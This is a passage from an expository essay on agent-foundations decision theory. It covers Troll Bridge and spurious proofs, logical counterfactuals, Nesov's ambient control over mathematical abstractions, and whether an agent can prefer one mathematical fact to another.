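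If the agent uses probabilities, the choice itself goes wrong. Suppose the agent assigns probability zero to anything it can refute and normally maximises expected utility, but crosses at once if its probability of crossing is zero. This exception is a version of the chicken rule, and the troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of it. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it is certain that crossing is worse than staying. It could then cross only because of the exception, so the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again implies that the agent is certain crossing leads to an explosion. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001, and no matter how unlikely it thinks it is that its reasoning is unsound.

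Exploration doesn't remove the problem if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing, despite good evidence that crossing is safe.

One reader replied that the agent's reasoning is sane. On this view, the agent had better not cross, because crossing would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player evaluating a move should work out what happens on the board before deciding whether the move is mad. A player who starts from "I would have to be mad to play that, so I would also play the rest of the game badly" may reject a good move only because it seems mad, even though it seems that way only because the player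 always rejects it.

*a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* traces the error to a single step in a nearly identical problem. In that step, one supposes that the agent acts and infers that its search for a proof must have succeeded. The inference is logically valid, but it goes from an effect to its cause. Pearl's interventions block such inferences by deleting the causal arrows that lead into the action, and the post concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent of this operation. The conjecture it argues against is Scott Garrabrant's, which says that the real consequences of an untaken action can be recognised by the lengths of proofs.

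Troll Bridge is a contrived problem in which the troll cares about the agent's reasons as well as its action. Slepnev had deliberately excluded such worlds from his model. Demski doesn't expect such problems to be common, but uses this one to test theories of what would happen if an agent took an action it doesn't take. The test is awkward because the troll exploits the same rule that blocks spurious proofs. Dropping the rule would let those proofs back in, and they arise in much more ordinary problems.

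### Doing without logical counterfactuals

One response is to look for a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be the case if some false statement of logic or mathematics were true. With such a theory, an agent could suppose that it takes the ten without concluding that arithmetic is inconsistent. Jessica Taylor argued in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) that nobody has given a good account of these claims and that in a sense nobody could, because anyone who reasons about an incoherent world for long enough will reach a contradiction.

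She starts with a robot that learns its source code is A. The robot believes it can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. To maintain that it could have done Y, the robot seems to need a possible world in which A returns Y, but no such world is coherent.

Taylor's first alternative is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain what it will do, so it can reason usefully about statements of the form "if I do Y, then …". Once it knows it didn't do Y, every such statement is trivially true. She calls this view counterfactual nonrealism and considers proof-based agents an example of it.

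This fits the way those agents work, but it makes anyone else's choice hard to assess. An observer who has worked out that a program returns Low can't say that High would have been better, because for the observer every statement about High is trivially true. Spurious proofs also remain a danger, since an agent may become sure of its action too early and then act on that certainty. Taylor agrees that nonrealists probably need something like the chicken rule, which leaves them open to the troll.

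The alternative she came to prefer lets the source code vary with the policy. If the robot had done Y on learning that its code was A, it would have had a different policy. The same code can't produce two policies, so the robot would have had some other code, B, and would not have seen that its code was A. This supposition is coherent because it changes a fact about the robot, not a fact about mathematics. A proof that A returns X is also harmless, since it doesn't show what would happen if the robot ran B. Taylor therefore thinks this approach doesn't need the chicken rule.

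The drawback is that the supposition affects the past. If the robot's code were B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Demski objected in the comments that such a world could be very different from ours, in ways that shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between left, which always gives a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5. To evaluate right, it has to imagine being a robot that goes right despite everything it has learned. Perhaps such robots mostly exist in worlds where right gives 100. The robot would then go right because of the reward in those worlds, which is irrelevant to its actual choice.

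Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are stranger still. If a program that maximises a certain payoff goes right, then either right has the highest payoff, or the program maximises something else, or it doesn't maximise anything. A logical counterfactual keeps the code fixed, so it requires the first possibility, which she finds the hardest to imagine. She accepted that her approach has a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat what sort of agent one is as depending on what one does. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange but still expected his objection to defeat it. Taylor doesn't consider the theory fully worked out, and it doesn't yet include a rule for choosing B.

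### Is there a correct answer?

With the two notes, it seems obvious that the agent would have got $10 by taking the ten. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is obvious because we look at the problem from outside. We wrote down a universe with a place for an agent, and we can put a different agent there. It is an ordinary truth of arithmetic that a program that returns 10 gets 10, and because this is a different program, we don't have to suppose anything impossible. In this sense there is a correct answer, and the agent with the spurious proof has it wrong.

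The agent can't view the problem from outside. It has to work out which part of the world is its own decision before it can imagine replacing it, and Demski and Garrabrant consider this most of the work. When the world also contains a predictor with different code, even an outsider has to decide whether to replace the predictor's calculation too. Causal and functional decision theorists can disagree about whether to do so even when they agree on every line of both programs.

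Even if we ask only that an agent's answers lead to good choices, not that they be correct, we still need facts about what the alternatives would have led to. The search that starts with the best outcome is encouraging, since it chooses well for itself without any theory of what would have happened otherwise. But a bad method can also lead to a good choice. Slepnev points out that if the long calculation in his example ended with a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the spurious proof could lead the agent to the right action. We would still not trust the method, because it leads to the same action when the other action's payoff is 10. To judge it, we have to compare its choices across many problems with the payoffs that the alternatives would have had.

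A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev shows that it can be unclear what counts as a good choice. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will predict whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this, proves that any number above 1 would leave it with nothing, and writes 1. This is the best reply to 9. But the human wrote 9 only because he expected the agent to reply this way, and he might not have done so against an agent that refused to give in. Whether the agent chose well therefore depends on whether we hold the human's 9 fixed when we imagine the agent writing a different number.

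The puzzle therefore remains even if agents simply invent their beliefs about untaken actions. As Demski and Garrabrant remark, people do something when they make decisions that reliably gets them the $10. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but these do her no harm because they concern the worse option. A formal agent can have equally absurd beliefs about the better option, and nobody has yet explained in general how people avoid this.

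## What would it take to control an abstraction?

The agents in the last two sections choose between sums of money, but a search for proofs works just as well when the outcome isn't physical. Nesov argued in the July 2010 discussion that if an agent can value mathematical abstractions, the notion of control has to describe how to control them. He didn't think physical outcomes would then need a separate account, because we can treat the real world as one more mathematical structure. Whether it makes sense to value an abstraction is another question, but an agent that does would need a way to work out which decision leads to which abstraction.

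### Open eyes and a lamp

The participant Nesov was answering had offered a test case, the parity of the number of your open eyes (whether it is odd or even). The parity is a function of you, since you can make the number odd by winking. But the participant would not ordinarily say that you control the parity, because it is abstract. If a lamp lit up whenever the number was odd, the participant would happily say that you control the lamp.

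Someone replied by asking whether the parity is any more abstract than your eyes being open, since both are about equally far from the underlying physics. Whether a lamp is on is also fairly abstract. Physics describes particles and fields, and an enormous number of particle arrangements count as an open eye or a lit lamp. Anyone who says you control the lamp already accepts that you can control something more abstract than particles.

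The lamp makes little difference to the choice, although it does mean that something across the room changes when you wink. Suppose you want the number of open eyes to be odd. You can keep both eyes open, which gives 2, close one, which gives 1, or close both, which gives 0. To choose well, you need to know that only closing one eye gives an odd number. Someone who wants the lamp to be on needs to know the same thing, and also how the lamp is wired.

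The objector accepted that people can use the word "control" as they please, but worried more that how much we value an action seems to depend on how we describe it. If we say that you control something as real as the laptop in front of you, the action sounds important. If we say that a nonexistent abstraction happens to be a function of you, it sounds pointless, since there are infinitely many such functions. Nesov replied that we can't assume in advance what an agent's preference is about. If you care only about lamps and laptops, the parity of your eyes won't matter to you unless somebody connects a lamp to it. That indifference comes from your own preference, and a theory that ruled out controlling the parity would assume it for every agent.

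### Two new symbols

In *Notion of preference in ambient control*, Nesov gives an account that covers the parity and the lamp in the same way. One example is an agent that returns either 1 or 2 and wants the square of that number, plus 2, to be prime.

1. Choose a background theory for the agent to reason in. This can be Peano arithmetic or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics.
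2. Add a symbol A for the actual action, with an axiom that defines it. For any program that returns a number, logicians can write a formula w(x) that the theory proves for that number and refutes for every other. The axiom is w(A).
3. Add a symbol U for the actual utility, with axioms that define it. In the example, U is 1 if A² + 2 is prime and 0 otherwise.
4. List the possible actions and the possible utilities. Here the possible actions are 1 and 2, and the possible utilities are 0 and 1.
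5. Let the agent search for proofs of statements of the form "if A = X, then U = Y", where X and Y are on the lists. When its time is up, it performs the X that goes with the best Y.

The statements in the last step are the moral arguments of Nesov's earlier post, but they contain no program code. The agent in the example soon finds two of them. If A = 1, then A² + 2 = 3, which is prime, so U = 1. If A = 2, then A² + 2 = 6, which is not prime, so U = 0. The agent therefore returns 1.

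The symbol A always has the same value as one of the actions on the list of possible actions, but A isn't on the list. The list contains pieces of text that the agent can recognise and act on regardless of their meaning. In Nesov's example, an agent pulls the second lever when it gets the text "2+2" or "5", but "4" and "A" are not instructions for it. If A were on the list, the agent could immediately prove that if A = A, then U = U, which wouldn't help it choose an action.

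Nesov assumes that someone supplies these lists. Like Savage's and Jeffrey's, his account therefore doesn't explain why the agent can pull the second lever.

The construction also depends on a difference between what is provable in the theory and what the agent proves. Since the agent in the example returns 1, the statement A = 1 is a theorem, but the agent stops searching before it finds a proof. Nesov allows various stopping rules, such as a maximum number of steps, a deadline, or a set of arguments, any of which ends the search. Under each rule, A = 2 contradicts the theory, but the agent stops before deriving the contradiction.

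### The utility function comes last

An agent's possible worlds, in Nesov's terms, are the outcomes that appear in the statements it has proved. They are usually a small part of the list of possible outcomes, and may have more in common with each other than the rest of the list does. Suppose the agent can return any whole number A from 1 to 39, and the outcome is A² + A + 41. The list of possible outcomes could contain every whole number, but the possible worlds are the 39 numbers 43, 47, 53 and so on up to 1,601, all of which are prime. This follows from the definition of the outcome, so nobody has to write it into the problem.

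Nesov derives the utility function from the definitions of A and U, whereas most theories of choice start with one. A function F counts as a utility function if the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can prove which possible utility F(X) equals for each possible action X. In the example, F(1) = 1 and F(2) = 0.

Without the second condition, a function that gives the value U for every input would qualify, which wouldn't help an agent that doesn't know U. The condition also rules out a more plausible candidate, world3, the version of Newcomb's problem that takes the agent's action as a parameter. Although world3(A) = U, the agent can't prove the value of world3(1) or world3(2), because both depend on the prediction, which matches a decision it hasn't made yet. The function that gives 1,000,000 for 1 and 1,000 for 2 meets both conditions, so the agent should take one box. This won't convince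 a causal theorist, who can reply that she doesn't need the exact amounts to see that world3(2) is larger than world3(1). But the definition shows where Nesov's agent differs from hers.

Nesov argues that an agent has at most one utility function for its possible actions. Suppose F and G both qualify and disagree about action X. Then the agent could prove that U has two different values if A = X, and so derive a contradiction from one of its possible actions. This argument applies only to what the agent can prove before it stops. Someone who already knows that A = 1 and U = 1 can make up a function with F(1) = 1 and F(2) = 1. This function meets both conditions, although the one the agent derived has F(2) = 0. The utility function is therefore unique only for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do.

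Once the agent has proved its moral arguments, it no longer needs the original definition of U. In the example, it can discard the part about primes and keep only the statements "if A = 1, then U = 1" and "if A = 2, then U = 0". Together with the definition of A, these determine U just as the original axioms did. A person looking at Savage's omelette table has such statements from the start, but Nesov's agent starts with separate definitions of the action and the utility and does most of its work turning them into such a table.

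### Same value, different definition

Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. This is an unusual use of the word, because the definition has to include the facts about the world that affect how well things go, as well as the agent's tastes. If the agent is a cook, for example, the definition has to describe eggs as well as the cook's tastes.

When Nesov proposed this in an earlier discussion, one reader objected that preference should be a function, not a program. Many programs compute the same function, and an agent with limited time may be able to prove things about one that it can't prove about another. Nesov answered that a program without inputs defines a single constant, and that how it defines the constant matters, not what the constant is.

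The agent that wants A² + 2 to be prime returns 1, so its actual utility is 1. Another agent, whose utility is simply defined as 1, has the same actual utility. If we knew only the value of U, we couldn't tell these agents apart, even though the first has a reason to return 1 and the second has no reason to return anything in particular.

*Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016) raises the same issue under the heading "Defining logical control". If a program contains the line x = 3, an agent should probably treat x as a constant and not try to improve it. If x is the result of running the agent's own source code, the agent should perhaps treat x as something it controls, although x is also a constant in this case. The same presumably applies if the code differs from the agent's own only by an added comment. It is hard to find a general rule that covers these cases.

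The difficulty is clearer in a version of Newcomb's problem from the same list. The predictor checks every string of up to k symbols for a proof that the agent takes only the opaque box, without ever running the agent, and puts $1,000,000 in that box if it finds one. The contents of the box then depend on whether such a proof exists, which is a purely mathematical fact. When k is large enough for the predictor to work out what the agent does, an agent that treats this fact as under its control takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000, while an agent that treats it as fixed takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

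If k is very small, no such proof exists, whatever the agent does. The box is therefore empty, and an agent that takes only that box gets nothing. So whether the agent controls the box's contents depends on k.

*Abstract open problems in AI alignment* suggests that the general answer probably involves a degree or quality of control, but leaves open how to define it. Control might vary in two ways. A program may match only part of the agent's output, for example by returning just its first digit, or it may match the output exactly but require a very long proof to show this. A single measure of control would have to combine the two.

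### Outcomes that are not programs

The agent only proves things about the definition of U and never runs it, so the definition doesn't have to be a program. It can be any set of axioms, and the object they define can be an infinite set, a real number or any other mathematical structure. One reader of Nesov's post gave Newton's laws as an example. We can state them in set theory although, in the reader's view, no program can compute them. An agent could still prove from them that energy is conserved, and use that to predict some of what will happen.

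Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button at least once in an endless future. A program that watched the button could return 1 as soon as someone pressed it, but it could never return 0 to report that no one ever would, because someone might still press it later. Even so, if the agent can return 1 to start a reliable machine that presses the button tomorrow, or 2 to destroy the button, it can prove what follows from each decision and choose between them.

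The outcome also doesn't need to have a past and a future, or to contain the agent. *Ambient decision theory*, a short reference entry on the theory, emphasises that an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. For example, the definition could be "the regular polygon with A + 3 sides", where A is the number the agent returns. If the agent returns 1, the polygon is a square, and if it returns 2, the polygon is a regular pentagon. Squares can tile a floor without gaps but regular pentagons can't, so an agent that wants the polygon to tile a floor should return 1. Its decision determines which polygon the definition refers to, without changing anything about squares or pentagons.

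Nesov concludes that control depends on determinism only in a logical sense, because the definition has to determine the object. Events inside the object may be random, or there may be no events at all, as in a polygon.

The definition doesn't have to determine everything about the object. Without the word "regular", "the polygon with A + 3 sides" fits many shapes. Every four-sided polygon can tile a floor, but only some five-sided ones can. So the agent can prove that if it returns 1, the polygon will tile, but it can't prove whether the polygon will tile if it returns 2. When a definition fits many structures, the agent can control what they all have in common.

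Nesov regards ordinary control over physical things as nearly a special case of this kind of control. He says "nearly" because the ordinary notion covers only the places where the agent visibly acts, and so leaves out a predictor's calculation. In a two-player game, you can control the other player's decision in his sense without being inside their head.

### Five cases

The following cases show how an abstraction can depend on a decision. The possible actions are again 1 and 2. The program agent2() has different code from the agent's, but the agent can prove that both programs return the same output.

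| What the agent values | If A = 1 | If A = 2 | Contains the symbol A? | Varies with the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A² + 2 is prime | 3: true | 6: false | Yes | Yes |
| A² + 1 is prime | 2: true | 5: true | Yes | No |
| 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime | true | true | No | No |
| agent2() returns 1 | true | false | No | Yes |
| The agent wins a bet on Goldbach's conjecture | unknown | the opposite | Yes | Yes, but the agent can't prove how |

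"Varies" means only that, as far as the agent can prove, different results follow from A = 1 and from A = 2, not that the truth changes.

The definition of A² + 1 contains the agent's action, but the result is prime either way, so an agent that only wanted A² + 1 to be prime would have no reason to prefer one action to the other. If the agent could also return 3, A² + 1 could be 10, which isn't prime, so the agent would have a reason not to return 3. Whether an agent controls something can therefore depend on the agent's options, even when the definition of the thing stays the same.

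The number 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, and no decision affects that. Nesov says that nothing is exempt from ambient control, because we can in principle give axioms for anything. But he adds that some definitions are constant for a given agent, meaning that they give the agent only one possible world. So his claim doesn't mean that agents can make numbers prime.

The definition of agent2() doesn't contain A either, but the function's output varies with the decision. An agent can't distinguish agent2() from the constant 2⁶¹ − 1 by checking whether A appears in the definition. It has to find a proof that connects the two programs. So Nesov wants the agent to reconstruct every dependence from the definitions, even those already written into the problem.

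Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the agent bets that it is true by returning 1 and that it is false by returning 2, with a payoff of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can prove that exactly one of the bets wins. But if it can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, it can't prove what it gets from either bet. It then has no moral arguments, and therefore no possible worlds and no utility function.

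More time might help the agent settle the conjecture. If it is false, a long enough calculation would find an even number that is a counterexample. If it is true, the agent's theory may contain no proof of it, in which case searching longer would not help.

Suppose the agent can also return 3, which declines the bet and gives it 0.4 for certain. This is the only action whose payoff it can prove, so an agent that acts only on proofs takes the 0.4. An agent that was 95 per cent sure of the conjecture would value the bet on its truth at 0.95 and take it. Probabilities for unproved statements are easy to use here because the conjecture is true or false whatever the agent does. An agent that assigned a probability to the output of agent2() would have to be more careful, since that output matches its own.

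### Four conditions

The cases suggest four conditions for controlling an abstraction, although Nesov doesn't list them. The first is a definition of what the agent values. An agent that wants "something elegant" to exist in mathematics can't prove theorems about it until somebody defines elegance. The definition has to be precise enough for the agent to compare its options, but it doesn't have to pick out a single object, as the polygons showed.

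The thing defined must also depend on the agent's decision. So the agent can't control whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, or whether A² + 1 is prime when the agent can return only 1 or 2.

The agent needs access to this dependence before it decides. The bet on Goldbach's conjecture doesn't meet this condition, at least for an agent that relies on proofs. The agent2() case can fail it in a different way. If the agent can't find the proof that the two programs match, its decision still determines what agent2() returns, but the agent can't take this into account.

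Finally, the agent needs a ranking of the possible results that applies to the descriptions in its proofs. Suppose an agent that prefers larger numbers proves that one action gives it the number of primes below a million, and that another gives it 78,000. It can't choose until it has calculated that there are 78,498 such primes. Nesov avoids this problem by assuming a list of possible outcomes from which the agent can pick the best.

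It is hard to define dependence without referring to what the agent can prove. For Nesov's agent, a result depends on the decision if the agent can prove different consequences for different actions. By that test, the result of the bet on Goldbach's conjecture doesn't depend on the decision, which seems wrong, because one bet wins and the other loses. But we can't just ask what follows from each action, regardless of what the agent can prove, because if the agent in fact returns 1, then A = 2 is false and everything follows from it.

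We could instead imagine a better mathematician who knows whether the conjecture is true but doesn't know what the agent will do. That mathematician could prove which bet wins, and so say how the result depends on the decision. The same idea works for agent2() if the mathematician knows that the two programs match but not what they return. But a mathematician who knew the output of agent2() would also know the agent's decision, so we have to exclude that knowledge too. A general rule for what to exclude would require already knowing which facts depend on the decision.

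### Infinitely many controlled abstractions

If an agent can control whether A² + 2 is prime, it can also control whether A + 1 is even, whether A + 2 is even, and so on without end. The objector in the 2010 discussion seems to have found this absurd.

But physical control has the same feature. When you wink, you change the distance between your eyelid and every grain of sand on earth, and nobody takes this as a reason to deny that you can wink. Nearly all these distances are irrelevant to you, so you ignore them when deciding whether to wink. An agent can ignore nearly all the abstractions it controls for the same reason. It doesn't have to list them, because it starts from the definition of what it values and works out how that depends on its decision.

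The number of abstractions is a problem only for an agent that values infinitely many of them. Suppose an agent wants A + n to be even for as many whole numbers n as possible, and weights them all equally. If it returns 1, the sum is even for every odd n, and if it returns 2, for every even n. Either way there are infinitely many successes and infinitely many failures, so the agent can't choose by counting. It could choose if the weights became smaller as n increased. These weights have to come from the agent's preference, because mathematics doesn't determine them.

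### What Nesov left open

In July 2010, Nesov said that his theory at the time had "known philosophical/mathematical bugs". He had hoped to keep it simple by letting agents have preferences only about how programs behave, as Wei Dai did. But when a valued concept doesn't refer to programs, there is no easy way to translate it into a preference about programs. Extracting the information from the concept's axioms may even be undecidable, meaning that no general method could be sure to do it. The agent would then have to work on it while deciding. Nesov thought logic was the best available tool but found it uncomfortable, and he wanted a simpler account that wouldn't need so much set theory or force a choice among so many logics.

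The first open problem at the end of *Notion of preference in ambient control* is how to formalise the condition that the agent still has time to search. This condition matters because an agent that learned its own decision with time to spare would no longer have a unique utility function. The chicken rule prevents one form of this, but Nesov's construction didn't include it.

Nesov's list also includes instrumental values and agents in games. Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for the sake of something else. In his construction only U has value, so to work out what a sharper knife or a new lemma is worth, an agent has to work out how it bears on U. In a game, the definition of each agent's utility involves the other agent's action, so each agent has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about that agent.

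People often simplify a decision by ignoring whatever is the same under both options and comparing the rest. One reader of the post found that any attempt to formalise this loses at Newcomb's problem. An agent gets the opaque box whether it takes one box or two, so it might leave that box out of the comparison, see a choice between $1,000 and nothing, and take both boxes. The simplification is safe only if the contents of the opaque box don't depend on the decision, and checking this requires the work the agent was trying to avoid.

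### Imitating the best agent

Another reader had earlier proposed including the rule of maximising utility among the agent's own axioms, and Nesov had shown that this leads to a contradiction. The reader came back with a version that avoids it. The agent no longer asks what would follow if it acted differently. It considers all possible agents, works out which of them does best, and does the same. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the axioms are

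- for every agent X, if X takes one box, X receives 1,000,000
- for every agent X, if X takes both boxes, X receives 1,000
- the best agent is the one that receives the most
- my decision is whatever the best agent decides.

It follows that the agent takes one box. The agent can safely prove this about itself because it compares its options by looking at other agents. The statement "I take both boxes" is false, so anything follows from it, but some possible agents do take both boxes, and they receive 1,000. The reader lets the agent see its options from outside, as we do when we see that a program that takes the $10 note gets $10.

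The method also works for some abstractions. If an agent wants A² + 2 to be prime, we can replace A with the output of agent X. The agents that return 1 get a prime number, so the agent returns 1.

One weakness is that an agent can copy another agent's decision without sharing its other properties. Suppose agents with short programs get 10 if they return 2, while agents with long programs get 5 if they return 1 and nothing if they return 2. The agents that do best have short programs and return 2, but an agent with a long program that imitates them gets nothing instead of the 5 it would get by returning 1. The reader's axioms for Newcomb's problem avoid this because they make the payoff depend only on the decision, a restriction Slepnev also placed on his model.

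A more serious weakness is that someone has to write the world as a function of X. When the prediction comes from agent2(), replacing only the call to agent() with X makes the agents that take both boxes look best. An agent that tries each action in turn makes the same mistake. To avoid it, we would have to replace agent2() with X as well, which we would do only if we already knew that the prediction depends on the decision. Nesov had raised the same objection to the reader's earlier axioms, which also stated from the start what each decision leads to.

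## Can an agent prefer one mathematical fact to another?

In the last section, Nesov's agent wanted A² + 2 to be prime and chose A accordingly. We assumed that an agent can have such a preference. But on a common account of what preferences are about, no agent can prefer one mathematical fact to another, even if it controls them.

### One proposition for all of mathematics

On that account, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "It rains on Sunday" is the set of worlds with rain on Sunday, and someone who prefers a dry Sunday ranks the set of worlds without rain that day higher. This works for the weather because it rains in some worlds and not in others. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so "2⁶¹ − 1 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both the set of all worlds, and therefore the same proposition. All mathematical falsehoods are also one proposition,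 the empty set.

This account describes poorly what a mathematician hopes for when she hopes that Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the account implies that she hopes for the same thing as someone who hopes that 2 + 2 is 4. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of that proposition is an average over all worlds, which is how good she already expects things to be. If the conjecture is false, the account implies that she hopes for something with a probability of zero and an undefined utility.

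Beliefs have the same problem, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* by Halpern and Pucella explains that an agent in the standard models knows every tautology (a statement true by its logical form alone), because tautologies are true at every possible world.

The problem also affects choices. "agent2() returns 1" is a mathematical statement, so it is true in every world or in none. An agent whose output always matches agent2()'s can control which is the case, but on this account it can't prefer one to the other. Anyone who thinks agents can control abstractions therefore needs a different account of preference.

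### Impossible worlds and sentences

One repair is to add impossible worlds, which don't obey the laws of logic. In the version that Halpern and Pucella describe, each impossible world has a list of statements that count as true there, and the list can contain anything. The agent may consider some of these worlds possible. The mathematician can then consider one world in which Goldbach's conjecture is true and another in which it is false, without knowing which of the two is impossible. If the first is worth 10 to her and the second 0, she has an ordinary preference for the first. The laws of logic stay the same, because a statement still counts as valid only if it is true in all the possible worlds.

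Another repair is to let preferences depend on sentences instead of sets of worlds. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) takes the agent's options to be short programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM, otherwise buy 100 shares of Google". The condition in such a program, called a test, is a piece of text, and two different tests may describe the same event. The paper proves that if the agent's preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, we can represent them by expected utility with some set of states and outcomes. The states therefore come from the agent's preferences, whereas Savage took them as given.

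Their main example is a 1982 experiment on lung cancer treatments. One group read how many of 100 patients survive each treatment, and the other read how many die.

| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

The second group read the same results as deaths per 100 patients, with 10 dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Only 18 per cent of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of the second. In the theory, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are different tests, so an agent can consistently treat them differently. A more careful agent can adopt an axiom that the two are equivalent, and must then treat them alike. For agents who reason badly, Blume and colleagues also allow states in which a test and its negation are both true, or neither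 is.

Both repairs allow for the mathematician's hope, but they also allow an agent to prefer "2 + 3 = 5" to "3 + 2 = 5". Most people would call that a preference about wording, not about numbers. We can't use the formal theories to distinguish the two kinds of preference, because in those theories the agent's axioms determine which sentences are equivalent. If we required her to accept every equivalence that holds in mathematics, all mathematical truths would again be a single proposition.

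Impossible worlds conflict with Herrmann's condition of austerity only once the agent has ruled them out, because the condition requires a model to contain only what the agent regards as a live possibility. While the mathematician is undecided, both of her worlds are live possibilities for her, so both belong in the model. If she then proves the conjecture, she has to drop the world in which it is false. Her hope was a preference because she was comparing the two worlds, and without that comparison the model can't represent her being glad that the conjecture is true.

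People seem to keep such attitudes. Someone who knows that the square root of 2 is not a fraction can still wish that it were. Representing her wish requires a world that she is certain is impossible, which is what Jeffrey objected to in the case of the coin that starts a war. A defender of austerity can reply that wishes like this don't guide choices, so decision theory can ignore them. This is a good reply for the square root of 2, but not for an agent that has proved what it will do, because that agent also can no longer assign a value to the alternative, which is an action it was supposed to be considering.

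### Preferences that make no difference

If no decision affects a fact, a preference about it usually makes no difference to what an agent should choose. Suppose the truth of Goldbach's conjecture is worth 10 to the mathematician, and she gives it a probability of 0.9. She can have tea, worth 3, or coffee, worth 2. Counting the conjecture, tea is worth 3 + 9 = 12 and coffee 2 + 9 = 11. Tea is better by 1, just as it would be if she didn't care about the conjecture, so we couldn't learn from her choice of drink that she hopes the conjecture is true.

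This works because the conjecture adds the same amount to both options, which isn't always the case. Suppose she has built her career on the conjecture and would badly need money if it were false. A dollar is worth 1 to her if the conjecture is true and 20 if it is false. Someone offers her a bet that costs her $1 if it is true and pays her $1 if it is false. The bet is worth −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1, so she should take it, even though she is 90% sure she will lose. If a dollar were worth 1 to her in both cases, the bet would be worth −0.8 and she should refuse it. She still can't affect whether the conjecture is true, but she can affect how much money she has if it is false, and she cares about that.

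### Utility without complete worlds

The accounts so far evaluate a choice by its results in complete states or worlds. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues that an agent doesn't need to evaluate complete worlds. It criticises a view it calls reductive utility, according to which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a utility function assigns a number to each world, and a program can calculate that number as precisely as we like. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, the agent's utility function has to include a procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks.

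Requiring that a program be able to calculate the utility rules out some simple preferences. Suppose your utility is 10 if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. As in the last section, a program that watches the button can report a press, but it can never report that no press will happen.

Demski replaces worlds with events and follows Jeffrey's framework, in which the agent gives each event a probability and a utility directly. A world would be an event specific enough to settle every question, and the theory doesn't require such an event to exist. An agent can therefore have beliefs and preferences about tables without first working out which arrangements of quarks are tables.

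To evaluate the button, such an agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second day, and so on.

| | Probability of never pressing | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0 |
| After one day without a press | 0.67 | −3.3 |
| After two days | 0.80 | −6 |
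| After three days | 0.89 | −7.8 |

The agent can calculate each of these figures from what has happened so far. It can also see that pressing the button now is worth 10, so it does so on the first day.

Demski's preferred version uses logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Such an agent can treat "Goldbach's conjecture is true" as an event with its own probability and utility, and can prefer one mathematical claim to another while both are open. But its beliefs about questions that no program can settle may never become correct. If there is some benefit in waiting to press the button, the agent may keep expecting to press it and never do so. Demski accepts that this agent is coherent and that its designers might still object strongly to what it does.

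Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed the argument and agreed that defining preferences in terms of fundamental physics is a problem. But she thought that Jeffrey's framework gives only a hint of a solution until somebody specifies the language of the events and how the agent revises their utilities. She also doubted that the framework makes the button easy to handle. Suppose a computer runs a randomly chosen program and presses the button if the program ever stops. An agent can calculate the probability that the button will be pressed by any given day. But the probability that it will ever be pressed is the probability that a random program stops, which no program can calculate. Having probabilities for events therefore helps with the button only if the agent's beliefs are simple enough.

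### From programs to structures

Wei Dai's agents rank the execution histories of programs. Nesov's account, in which axioms define what the agent values, also allows preferences about things unrelated to programs.

For example, suppose an agent returns 1 to select the set of all fractions or 2 to select the set of all real numbers, which also includes numbers such as π. It wants a set whose members nobody could put in a numbered list, even an endless one. Georg Cantor proved that the fractions can be listed this way but the real numbers can't. The agent can prove this from the axioms of set theory, so it returns 2. Programs can work with descriptions of some real numbers, but no program can go through all of them one by one, so it isn't obvious which program's run the agent should prefer.

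This agent ranks mathematical structures, or classes of structures if its definition fits several. It compares the statements it can prove from A = 1 with those it can prove from A = 2, rather than comparing sets of worlds, so it doesn't matter that mathematical truths hold in every possible world.

But some preferences have no clear meaning even though the definition is precise. Cantor also asked whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Logicians later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute that such a set exists. An agent that wants its set to have this intermediate size may not know whether that is possible. It could adopt another axiom that settles the question, but mathematicians disagree about which one, and some doubt that the question has an answer.

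### Which computations the universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, presents a theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the physical universe. Such an agent values computations rather than physical states. For example, a selfish agent cares about the computation that its own source code performs on its experiences, and an agent that wants diamonds cares about simulations of the physics that defines what a diamond is.

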